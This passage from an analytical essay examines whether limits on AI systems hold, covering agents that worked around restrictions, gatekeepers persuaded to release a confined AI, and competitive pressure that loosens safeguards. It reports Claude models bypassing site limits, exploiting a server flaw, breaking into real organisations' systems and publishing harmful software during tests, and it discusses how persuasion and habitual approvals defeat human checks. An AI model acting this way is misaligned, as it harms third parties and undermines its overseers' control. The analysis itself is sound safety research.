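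Missing or confusing instructions can explain these incidents, although they look like the drives to gain resources and to replicate. People who examined the code Sakana released found no instruction to leave the time limit alone. The limit appears to have been part of the experiment script, which the system was supposed to edit. The script that launched itself seems to have resulted from the system misreading a confusing prompt about how to run the experiment. A system cannot defy a limit that nobody has told it about, but an unstated limit also provides no protection.

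More recent agents have got around restrictions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases involving the company's model Claude. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It sometimes reached data that required a token or a fee, and sometimes got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. It also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies, but Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

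Anthropic responded by tightening its restrictions. It cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reported that the evaluations would stay offline until the company could guarantee control of its agents.

Anthropic had published an assessment of four more serious incidents in September. In each, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network as a security exercise. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access. The models broke into the systems of real organisations. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

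In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. To publish it, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number, so it looked for money to buy one. When that search failed, it found a free email service instead. Omohundro's chess robot also seeks money as a step towards a goal that has nothing to do with money.

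Such incidents are rare in the company's records. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched, and found no others as severe. But they may be rare only because models seldom met the same circumstances. When researchers built a simulated exercise with no solution inside its permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30% of runs. These figures come from simulations, and the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that they were in one, so the rates on real systems could be quite different.

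Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a separate case involving real systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately left the internet connected during its tests. Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), and some of those actions affected real people and organisations.

Together, these cases support part of Omohundro's argument. An agent can treat a limit as a problem to solve when the limit gets in the way of its task, even if nobody has given it a utility function. This counts against Loosemore's view that only a logical maximiser would behave this way.

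The agents differed from the chess robot in other respects. A robot that cared only about its task would keep attacking computers after learning that they were real. Mythos 5 stopped in reruns where researchers gave it unambiguous evidence that the computers were real, although weaker evidence made little difference. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead with the attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

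These models seem to have been somewhat disposed to obey, but also to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, which Anthropic calls "biased reasoning". Mythos 5 kept concluding that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. This was a little like the robot stepping back to eleven feet, since a rule against harming real systems does not apply to simulated ones. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning. This suggests that developers can strengthen the disposition to obey, though nobody has proved that it will hold.

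A strong push to finish the task is enough to explain the incidents, so they do not by themselves show a lasting drive for resources. A system with such a drive would gather money or computing power before it had a use for them, keep them after finishing its task, or pursue them across unrelated tasks. Mythos 5 instead looked for money when its next step required some. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned exercise, coordination between agents, or attempts to evade oversight. Its findings cannot rule out a hidden goal, because they rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which does not always reveal everything that influences them.

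An agent that seeks resources only for its current task is easier to limit than one with lasting goals, because its reason to break the limit ends with the task. This helps most when tasks are short, but Omohundro's S1 would design new hardware and a worldwide defence against malicious AI. A system working on projects that large could benefit from more resources for as long as it ran.

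## Could an AI talk its designers into lifting the limits?

A system can keep within every proven limit and still ask people for looser ones, as the chess robot does when it asks its owner for another 100 hours. The central objection to Omohundro's plan is that a very capable system would be good at getting a yes. It has three premises:

1. The system would do better, by its own goal, with looser limits.
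2. It communicates with people who can loosen them.
3. It can persuade at least one of those people, or as many as the rules require.

If all three are true, the limits are only as strong as the people in charge of them, however sound the proofs are.

The objection concerns a system skilled enough to win its owner's agreement whether or not its case is good, so his consent would be no evidence that loosening the limit was safe. The persuasion could still be honest. If the robot shows its owner that another 100 hours would produce excellent chess, he may be right to agree. People also lift limits for profit or convenience, without any persuasion from the system.

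The first premise depends on the basic drives and is most plausible for a system with long-term work to do. Writers were discussing the other two premises decades before Omohundro presented his plan.

### Good, Vinge and Chalmers

The British mathematician I. J. Good expected intelligent machines to gain influence by giving advice. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he predicted that they could make useful political and economic suggestions. He thought this would work well if the suggestions were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

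Eight years later, Good was more worried, and in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) he proposed an association to deal with the dangers of ultra-intelligent machines. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes his reply to people who wanted to keep control of the power switch. The machine could recommend who should operate it, Good said, and could later replace those operators with robots. He concluded that people should watch a machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

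Good's machine helps to choose its guard, so it does not have to persuade a determined one. His warning is especially relevant to S1, the first system in Omohundro's series, because its engineers would be asking it for advice on how to control AI and could not treat every suggestion on that subject as an attempt to escape.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and examine their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he argued, they could surely come up with helpful advice that would also happen to set them free.

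If an AI thinks a million times faster than a person, it has almost two years to prepare its next message while the person spends one minute reading the last one. A limit on running time would not change this much. At that speed, the chess robot's 100 hours would amount to about 11,400 years of human thought. A cap on the number of calculations would restrict it more effectively than a cap on hours.

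But speed alone may not be enough. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. A confined AI that knew little about its designers might likewise spend centuries on a message that failed to persuade them.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter arrangement, in which people watch an AI that exists inside a virtual world. According to *David Chalmers' "The Singularity"*, a summary of his paper, he argued that such a system is useful only if some information gets out, which means it can't be leakproof. An AI that could communicate with its observers might work out human psychology from inside the virtual world and persuade them to release it.

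This makes the second premise hard to deny for any system worth running. The third could still be false, because the information that gets out might be far too little to persuade anyone. Chalmers still recommended building the first such systems in virtual worlds.

### Yudkowsky's games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky began testing the third premise with a role-playing game. He played a confined AI in a private text chat, and the other player, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking to him for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could win a small payment simply by refusing to let the AI out.

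Yudkowsky won both games he describes on his website. Nathan Russell let him out in March 2002, giving up $10, and David McFadzean let him out that July, giving up $20. Yudkowsky (2002) wrote in a mailing-list post, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, that the second game took about four hours. He later played three more for much larger stakes, winning the first and losing the other two.

Yudkowsky has not published his methods. He explained at the time that readers of a transcript would tell themselves the same argument would never have worked on them. The secrecy also means that nobody else can check what happened. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and five games would not tell us much even with transcripts. Three releases in five games are statistically compatible with a true release rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and the players were not a random sample.

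The rules Yudkowsky wrote after the second game also favour the AI in ways a real company could avoid. One gatekeeper alone decides whether to release the AI, and he may not consult friends. If he tests something the AI has offered, such as a cure for a disease, the AI player decides the result of the test.

On the other hand, a real system might be far more persuasive than a human player. A real gatekeeper would have more to lose by agreeing, and perhaps more to gain. The games are best taken as a warning that some people who feel sure they would refuse are wrong. They do not show that confinement is useless, and at least one person who let the AI out has said he still supports confinement.

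### A small chance, many times

A guard who is very hard to persuade may still give way eventually. Suppose that each exchange with the system has a 0.1% chance of ending with the guard lifting a limit, and that the exchanges are independent. The chance of at least one success in n exchanges is one minus the chance that all of them fail:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

This is about 9.5% for 100 exchanges, about 63% for 1,000, and over 99% for 5,000. A system that answered 50 questions a day would reach 1,000 exchanges in 20 days.

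One remedy is to require two people to agree before lifting the limits. If each independently has a 0.001 chance of being persuaded in a given exchange, the chance of persuading both in the same exchange is one in a million, or about 0.1% over 1,000 exchanges.

However, this protection depends on one person's approval lapsing if the other refuses. If each approval stands once given, the system can persuade the two people at different times. Each has a 63% chance of giving way at some point in 1,000 exchanges, so the chance that both do is 0.63 × 0.63, or about 40%.

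People who hear the same argument don't judge it independently either. An argument that persuades one engineer is likely to appeal to a colleague with the same training, and the first engineer may influence the second. The table shows how quickly the protection weakens, even when both have to agree in the same exchange.

| Chance that the second person agrees if the first does | Chance that both agree at least once in 1,000 exchanges |
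|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 0.1% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 63% |

Dependence between exchanges has the opposite effect. Suppose nine guards in ten would never give way, while the tenth has a 1% chance of doing so in each exchange. The average is still 0.1% per exchange, but the chance that a randomly chosen guard gives way within 1,000 exchanges is only about 10%. The company may not know which kind of guard it has, and each new guard adds a separate 10% chance of someone giving way.

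The calculation also assumes that failure has no consequences for the system. If each failed attempt carries a 1% chance that staff notice and permanently shut the system down, it is about ten times as likely to be caught as to succeed on any given try. Its chance of ever succeeding is then about 9%, however many exchanges it might otherwise have had. Noticing an attempt depends on staff being able to tell persuasion from ordinary advice.

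All these results depend on the 0.1% figure, which is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real figure for a trained guard, but researchers have measured how well AI systems can persuade other people.

### What the persuasion experiments found

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

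The human persuaders included online workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and did about eight hours of paid research. Some 43 of them came back for a second round after about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's position, compared with people who had chatted about something non-political.

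| Persuader | Average shift (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| AI | About 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Online workers | 4.7 |

Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those paired with the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% in the groups paired with humans. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The average gift rose by about 21 pence with the AI and by about 7 pence with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

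The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, but false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how often it had done so.

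*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models with standard campaign advertisements in two experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

In these studies, researchers put people into a conversation about the topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to find its own openings. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who first used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks without any persuasion. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary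 chatbot for those eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The single open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points, while the covert campaign moved it by 1, too little to distinguish from zero. On a fuller three-question measure, the covert effect was statistically significant but only about a tenth as large as the open one.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot seldom delivered its covert message. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw the message. But the message also had little effect on people who did see it. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the subject had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose habits gave it the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. This is some evidence against treating each exchange as an independent chance to persuade, at least when each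 one is only a passing remark.

### From voters and donors to trained staff

An engineer who controls an AI's limits has more at stake than someone answering a survey. A participant loses nothing by agreeing with a policy and very little by giving away a £1 bonus, but an engineer who improperly lifts a limit could lose her job and cause serious harm. An average shift of 13 points out of 100 is therefore weak evidence of how often a conversation would persuade an engineer to lift a limit she is supposed to keep in place.

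The experiments suggest that expertise may offer only limited protection. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. But the more knowledgeable participants were members of the public who knew something about a policy, not specialists in the system they were talking to.

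A guard would also know that she was talking to an AI, but this alone may not help much. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which labeling messages as AI-generated made them no less persuasive. But a trained guard would also have a specific reason to be suspicious, which a label doesn't provide. Velez and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that are more relevant to her situation. One found that chatbots are less persuasive when people think they are biased, and the other found that a brief lesson in AI literacy helps protect people from political persuasion.

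The setting, however, puts a guard in a worse position than a voter. The covert chatbot struggled because people rarely raised the right subject, but S1's engineers would discuss its limits and its successor's safeguards as part of their normal work. Their conversations would therefore be more like the single open discussion than the eight weeks of passing remarks. They would also have seen the system give good advice for months, which might make them trust it more than a survey participant trusts a stranger.

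In 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing whether the company's conversational AI, LaMDA, used discriminatory or hateful language. After many conversations he came to believe that it was sentient, and in April 2022 he sent executives a document arguing this. Google's reviewers told him that the evidence did not support his claim. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and took his story to *The Washington Post*. Google put him on leave in June and dismissed him in July.

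There is no sign that LaMDA was trying to achieve anything. Google had trained it to hold convincing conversations, and that was enough to win over Lemoine, whose job was to test it critically. We can't tell from a single case how common this is, and Lemoine's own beliefs and interests may have mattered as much as anything LaMDA produced.

The case offers some support for shared control. Lemoine could not change LaMDA's status on his own, and the colleagues who reviewed his evidence disagreed with him. But he then acted outside the company's procedures. A rule requiring two people to approve a change would not stop a persuaded engineer who had the technical means to make it alone.

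### Making persuasion harder, and what it costs

Designers could try to make the first premise false by building an agent that gains nothing by persuading its operator. If they cannot, they can still make persuasion less likely to work, though every method makes the system less useful.

One safeguard is to limit how much the AI can say. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to about 55 words every minute and a half, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or nearly a third. It was still as persuasive as a coached elite debater, so shorter messages alone are not enough.

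A system that could answer only yes or no would send one bit per answer. A thousand answers could encode about 125 characters of text, which leaves very little room for an argument. But a single false answer can do great harm if the question is whether the design for S2 is safe. Narrow channels therefore work best when people can check each answer without trusting the system. A mathematical proof meets this condition if it goes straight to a proof checker, because persuasion can't affect whether the checker accepts it.

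Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a similar idea for arms control, which they credit to Carl Shulman. A country could give machine inspectors unlimited access to its secrets if the inspectors could report only treaty violations. The country would give up little privacy, but the inspectors could not explain a suspicious pattern that fell short of a violation.

Restricting S1's output to prevent persuasion would hamper some tasks in Omohundro's plan more than others. S1 could send its proofs through a checker with little loss. But its work on human values and a social contract would consist largely of arguments for people to read, so a channel too narrow for persuasion would also be too narrow for that work.

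**No single person should be able to lift a limit.** The calculations above suggest that approvals should expire quickly and that the system's controls should physically require two people's approval. The second person should preferably not talk to the system, and should judge the request from evidence that other people have gathered. Yudkowsky suggested a version of his game with a committee of gatekeepers who could report their conversations to one another, but he left it to others to try.

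The second person then knows less about the system and cannot ask it questions, so they will mistakenly refuse more requests. If each person wrongly turns down one good request in five, a single approver lets through 80% of good requests and two independent approvers let through only 64%. Changes will also take longer, and the company needs two people who understand the work well enough to decide.

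Before turning the system on, the company can write down what evidence would justify loosening each limit. Staff then only have to check for that evidence, however good the system's arguments are. The evidence has to come from tests that the system neither runs nor reports. Otherwise the staff are in the position of Yudkowsky's gatekeeper, whose opponent decides how every test turns out. The company also has to make these requirements hard to change, or the system could argue for new ones.

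A compulsory delay would help, because persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a short delay might achieve little. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that presented social media favourably still had about 60% of its effect after three weeks. A delay long enough to remove most of the effect could hold up a useful medical discovery for months.

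Fixed conditions also rule out some good decisions. Suppose the chess robot's owner decides beforehand to grant another 100 hours only if an independent referee confirms that it won at least 70 games in the first 100 hours. If it wins 60 and asks anyway, he can refuse without considering its reasons. But he will also refuse if a power cut prevented 20 games, even though the robot won 60 of the 80 it played and was good enough to deserve the time.

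## Limits that people lift without being deceived

The chess robot's owner might give it another 100 hours without any persuasion by the robot. He might do it because a rival's robot has no time limit, or because his own has never caused trouble and renewing its time has become a chore.

### Why owners would release a restricted system

Sotala and Yampolskiy expect the owners of "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, to turn them into systems that act on their own, which would be more dangerous but also far more useful. They suggest Omohundro's scaffolding as a possible example of an oracle, because its early systems would solve problems within set limits.

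One reason people lift limits is speed. In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, so nobody can approve each trade. Sotala and Yampolskiy expect traders to adopt most advances towards general AI for the same reason. The US military wanted operators to supervise weapons and step in if something went wrong, rather than order each attack. Operators of some missile defences already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. If one side lets its weapons attack without human approval, the other may have little choice but to do the same.

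Omohundro's 2013 article starts from the claim that similar pressures, military and economic, are driving the rapid development of autonomous systems. This is awkward for his plan, because the buyers who most want such systems also have the strongest reasons to reject a limited one. An air force, for example, would have little use for a drone that shut down whenever a sensor reading was unusual.

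Desperate people have a different motive for releasing an AI, a point Sotala and Yampolskiy credit to James Miller. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of surviving his illness, and releasing an AI would raise that chance to 5% but might kill many strangers. If he cares mainly about his own survival, releasing the AI is rational. A government losing a war could reason the same way.

A limit can also remain formally in place but become meaningless as people's trust grows. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss APACHE, a program that gives doctors medical advice. As doctors come to trust it, they may start to follow its recommendations automatically and find them hard to challenge. They also have a selfish reason to comply, because a doctor who loses a patient after following the program can cite its advice, while one who overrides it has to defend her own judgement.

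### Why two careful firms might both loosen their limits

Suppose two firms share a market worth $100 million a year. If their AI systems have equally strict limits, each firm earns $50 million. If only one firm loosens its limits, its product improves, so it earns $70 million and its rival earns $30 million. But each firm that loosens its limits makes an industry-wide accident more likely, which adds an expected cost of $15 million a year for both firms. The table gives their annual earnings after these costs, in millions of dollars.

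| | Firm B keeps its limits | Firm B loosens its limits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A keeps its limits** | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 15, B: 55 |
| **Firm A loosens its limits** | A: 55, B: 15 | A: 20, B: 20 |

A and B each earn $5 million more by loosening their limits, whatever the other does. If each firm looks only at this year's earnings, both loosen them and end up with $20 million instead of $50 million. They can do this even if they fully understand the danger, because each firm bears only part of the harm it causes. The table also leaves out harm to the public.

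If loosening brought a fine of more than $5 million a year, each firm would do better to keep its limits. Even without a fine, if B copies A after a year, A gains $5 million in the first year and then loses $30 million every year after that. A patient firm might therefore hold back, unless it thinks its rival is about to loosen anyway. Miller argues that this suspicion grows with the number of developers, because each can reason that if it doesn't take a risk, another will take it first.

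### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

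Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the stricter measures "unilaterally".

Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, but they depend on its competitors. They cover "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk. That promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and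 its own fall short of theirs. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate.

Anthropic's main reason resembles the problem of the two firms. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post announcing the change. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to provide some of the strongest safeguards, including security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

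These reasons are serious, but a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and losing ground to competitors is the most predictable disadvantage. Anthropic gave up the commitment because it seemed likely that it would have to stop while less careful rivals moved ahead, though it acknowledged that this had not yet happened. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies are worthless.

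The conditional promises could in principle solve the two firms' problem. If each firm promised to keep its limits as long as the other did, and each could check that the other was doing so, neither could profit by loosening first. Both would then choose to earn $50 million rather than $20 million. But the firms need reliable information about each other, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough to tell whether its conditions apply.

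The criticism became much more public in November, just before Anthropic sold shares on the stock market. *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, "yet races to build it first". It accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Omohundro's co-author Max Tegmark. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says that the Center joined the coalition behind the statement, while Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the Center organised it.

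The statement does not mention the pause commitment by name. It is fair to say the commitment was "weakened", but "quietly" is harder to defend, because Anthropic published the new text with a long explanation on the day it took effect. The company also added requirements, including regular public reports on the risks of its models and outside review of some of them. These requirements make its decisions easier to judge but don't oblige it to stop.

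On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said no safety incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the essay it quotes, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) accepts that competition can drive a race to the bottom but argues that a leading company can also pull its rivals towards better practices. He rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

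The delay shows that a company can slow down without a binding promise. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, although one morning's trading can't show what a long pause would cost. But a voluntary delay lasts only as long as the company chooses. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes the essay but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

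### The return of GPT-4o

Users can also pressure a company. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 in its chatbot, ChatGPT, and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from the menu. Many users protested. Some preferred GPT-4o for their work, and others had grown attached to its warm manner and described its removal as losing a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could have it back, and he later promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

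There is no evidence that GPT-4o sought its own return. OpenAI had trained it partly on people's judgements of its answers. Such training favours a model that people like, which is enough to explain people's attachment to it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem.

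OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so bringing the model back did not mean giving up a safety measure. The case is still relevant to Omohundro's requirement that a system shut down reliably, because customers can demand that the owner restart a program even if a proof guarantees that it stops. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that it might become impossible to reset an AI that people had come to rely on.

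OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o. In January 2026 it gave about two weeks' notice that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI went ahead despite renewed protests, though the earlier pressure had delayed the removal by six months. The pressure might have been harder to resist if GPT-4o had been running hospitals or if most customers had still depended on it.

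### Permission requests

People who use coding agents often make smaller decisions of this kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, normally asks permission before it changes a file or runs a command that could have lasting effects. Users can approve each request or let the agent proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

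Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. This suggests that many of them were still watching the work as a whole instead of approving each step. That can be a sensible way to supervise an agent whose mistakes are easy to undo, but it works less well for an action that does its damage at once, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Part of the difference may also arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

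Users who still receive permission requests seldom refuse them. In a March 2026 post about a new automatic mode for Claude Code, Anthropic wrote that users approve 93% of requests. The figure alone does not show whether users read what they approve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and a careful user and a bored user each approve 93%. The careful user might refuse the ten harmful requests and 60 harmless ones. The bored user might refuse 70 at random and let through about nine of the ten harmful ones.

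Anthropic's automatic mode gives many of these decisions to another AI model, which blocks actions it judges dangerous. In a test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, this model missed 17%. That is a substantial failure rate, but the company has measured it, while few employers know how many harmful requests their staff would approve.

### Whether people should hand over decisions at all

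In late November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about handing much larger decisions to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive far less. Amodei said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but he has also said that they will want to stay in charge in many cases, even where AI would decide better.

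Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei believes AI should remain subject to democratic processes even if it could govern more efficiently. Amodei said the Axios report confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

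Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a single car, but many small tasks can add up to control over an institution. In the APACHE example, each doctor accepts advice about one patient, until the program in effect determines clinical decisions without any hospital having decided that it should. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that people will no longer understand the systems that run finance, politics and science. People might then keep the legal right to overrule an AI but have no way of knowing when to use it.

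### Earned trust and habit

Omohundro intended engineers to relax the limits in stages as their proofs improved. Lifting a limit is therefore a failure of his plan only if the people who lift it lack evidence that the system will behave well without it.

Self-driving cars are a favourable example because they can produce such evidence. Crashes are common enough to count, people outside the company can see them, and human drivers provide a comparison. If a system completes n independent trials with no failure, there is a simple rule for how much this shows. With 95% confidence, its failure rate is below about

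3 ÷ n

After 3,000 safe trips, the rate of serious crashes is probably below 0.1%. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million trials would take about three million trials without a failure. Nobody can test a worldwide defence against malicious AI three million times, so its designers would need a different kind of evidence, such as a proof or a detailed understanding of how the system works.

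If the chess robot has spent 100 hours on a locked machine without using another computer, its owner has learned that the lock works, but little about what the robot would do without it. To find out, he could unlock one unimportant computer, watch closely, and make sure he can lock it again. People who lift limits out of habit skip this test and treat good behaviour under a limit as proof that the limit is unnecessary.

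Collecting better evidence takes time, and competition makes it harder for developers to wait. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models could help people with dangerous biology, but such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Amodei has proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. Two weeks may be enough to find faults that appear in ordinary use, but not those that take months to show.

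A company can also test whether its staff still exercise judgement. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal to check whether an AI is trustworthy by mixing questions with known answers into the ones people ask it. The same method would work on the people who approve the AI's requests. The company could slip in harmless imitations of dangerous requests and count how many the staff approve. If they approve most of them, the company should change how it reviews requests before it relaxes any more limits.

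## How much can an AI do on a fixed budget of computing power?

An AI may become able to do more within a fixed resource limit over time, because better programs get more out of the same hardware. An owner setting a limit therefore has to judge what a system could do within it both now and several years later.

### The best design for each budget

In his 2012 chapter, Omohundro imagines a perfectly rational designer who can choose any program that runs within a fixed computing budget. As the budget grows, the best type of design changes. The first four examples in the table are Omohundro's.

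| Design, from smallest budget to largest | Example |
|---|---|
| Constant action | An agent that always moves left, in a world where the reward is at the far left |
| Stimulus and response | An agent that heads for the centre of a grid, sensing only which side of the centre it is on |
| Simple learning | An agent that tries two levers until it is fairly sure which pays better, then keeps pulling that one |
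| Deliberation | An agent that works out which of several complicated worlds it is in, then plans for that one |
| Reasoning about its own reasoning | A chess program that decides which positions deserve more thought |
| Self-improvement | A chess program that redesigns itself completely |

Above all of these is the fully rational agent, which works out the expected utility of every possible plan. Omohundro puts the cost of one such decision at roughly

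N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ

steps. Here N is the number of moments the agent looks ahead, S is the number of things it might sense at each moment, and A is the number of actions open to it. If all three are ten, the decision takes about 10²¹ steps. Looking eleven moments ahead takes about 10²³, so one more moment of foresight costs over a hundred times as much computation.

This is an extreme case of a general pattern Omohundro expects. Extra resources never make the best program worse, but each unit usually adds less than the one before. The first units let a program model the broad structure of its world, and later ones only add detail.

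Because of diminishing returns, limiting an AI's computing power sacrifices less performance. Suppose the chess robot wins 60 games in 100 with one computer, 72 with two, 79 with four and 83 with eight. With four computers instead of eight, it wins only four fewer games. Omohundro's rule for sharing resources among several systems is to keep adding to each one while the gain exceeds the cost, and a cautious owner can count danger as well as expense. If the electricity and added risk of each extra computer are as bad to him as losing two games, he should stop at four, because the next four add only one win each.

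This is less reassuring for tasks that either succeed or fail. A system searching for a proof may have nothing to show until it finds one, so halving its budget could make it useless. Much of the work Omohundro gives to S1, such as proving S2 safe, is like this.

A system with too small a computing budget to improve itself could still design a better system. Omohundro notes that an effective designer can be simpler than the systems it designs. His plan depends on this, but a system trying to get around its limits could exploit it too.

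### Too weak to use or too strong to trust

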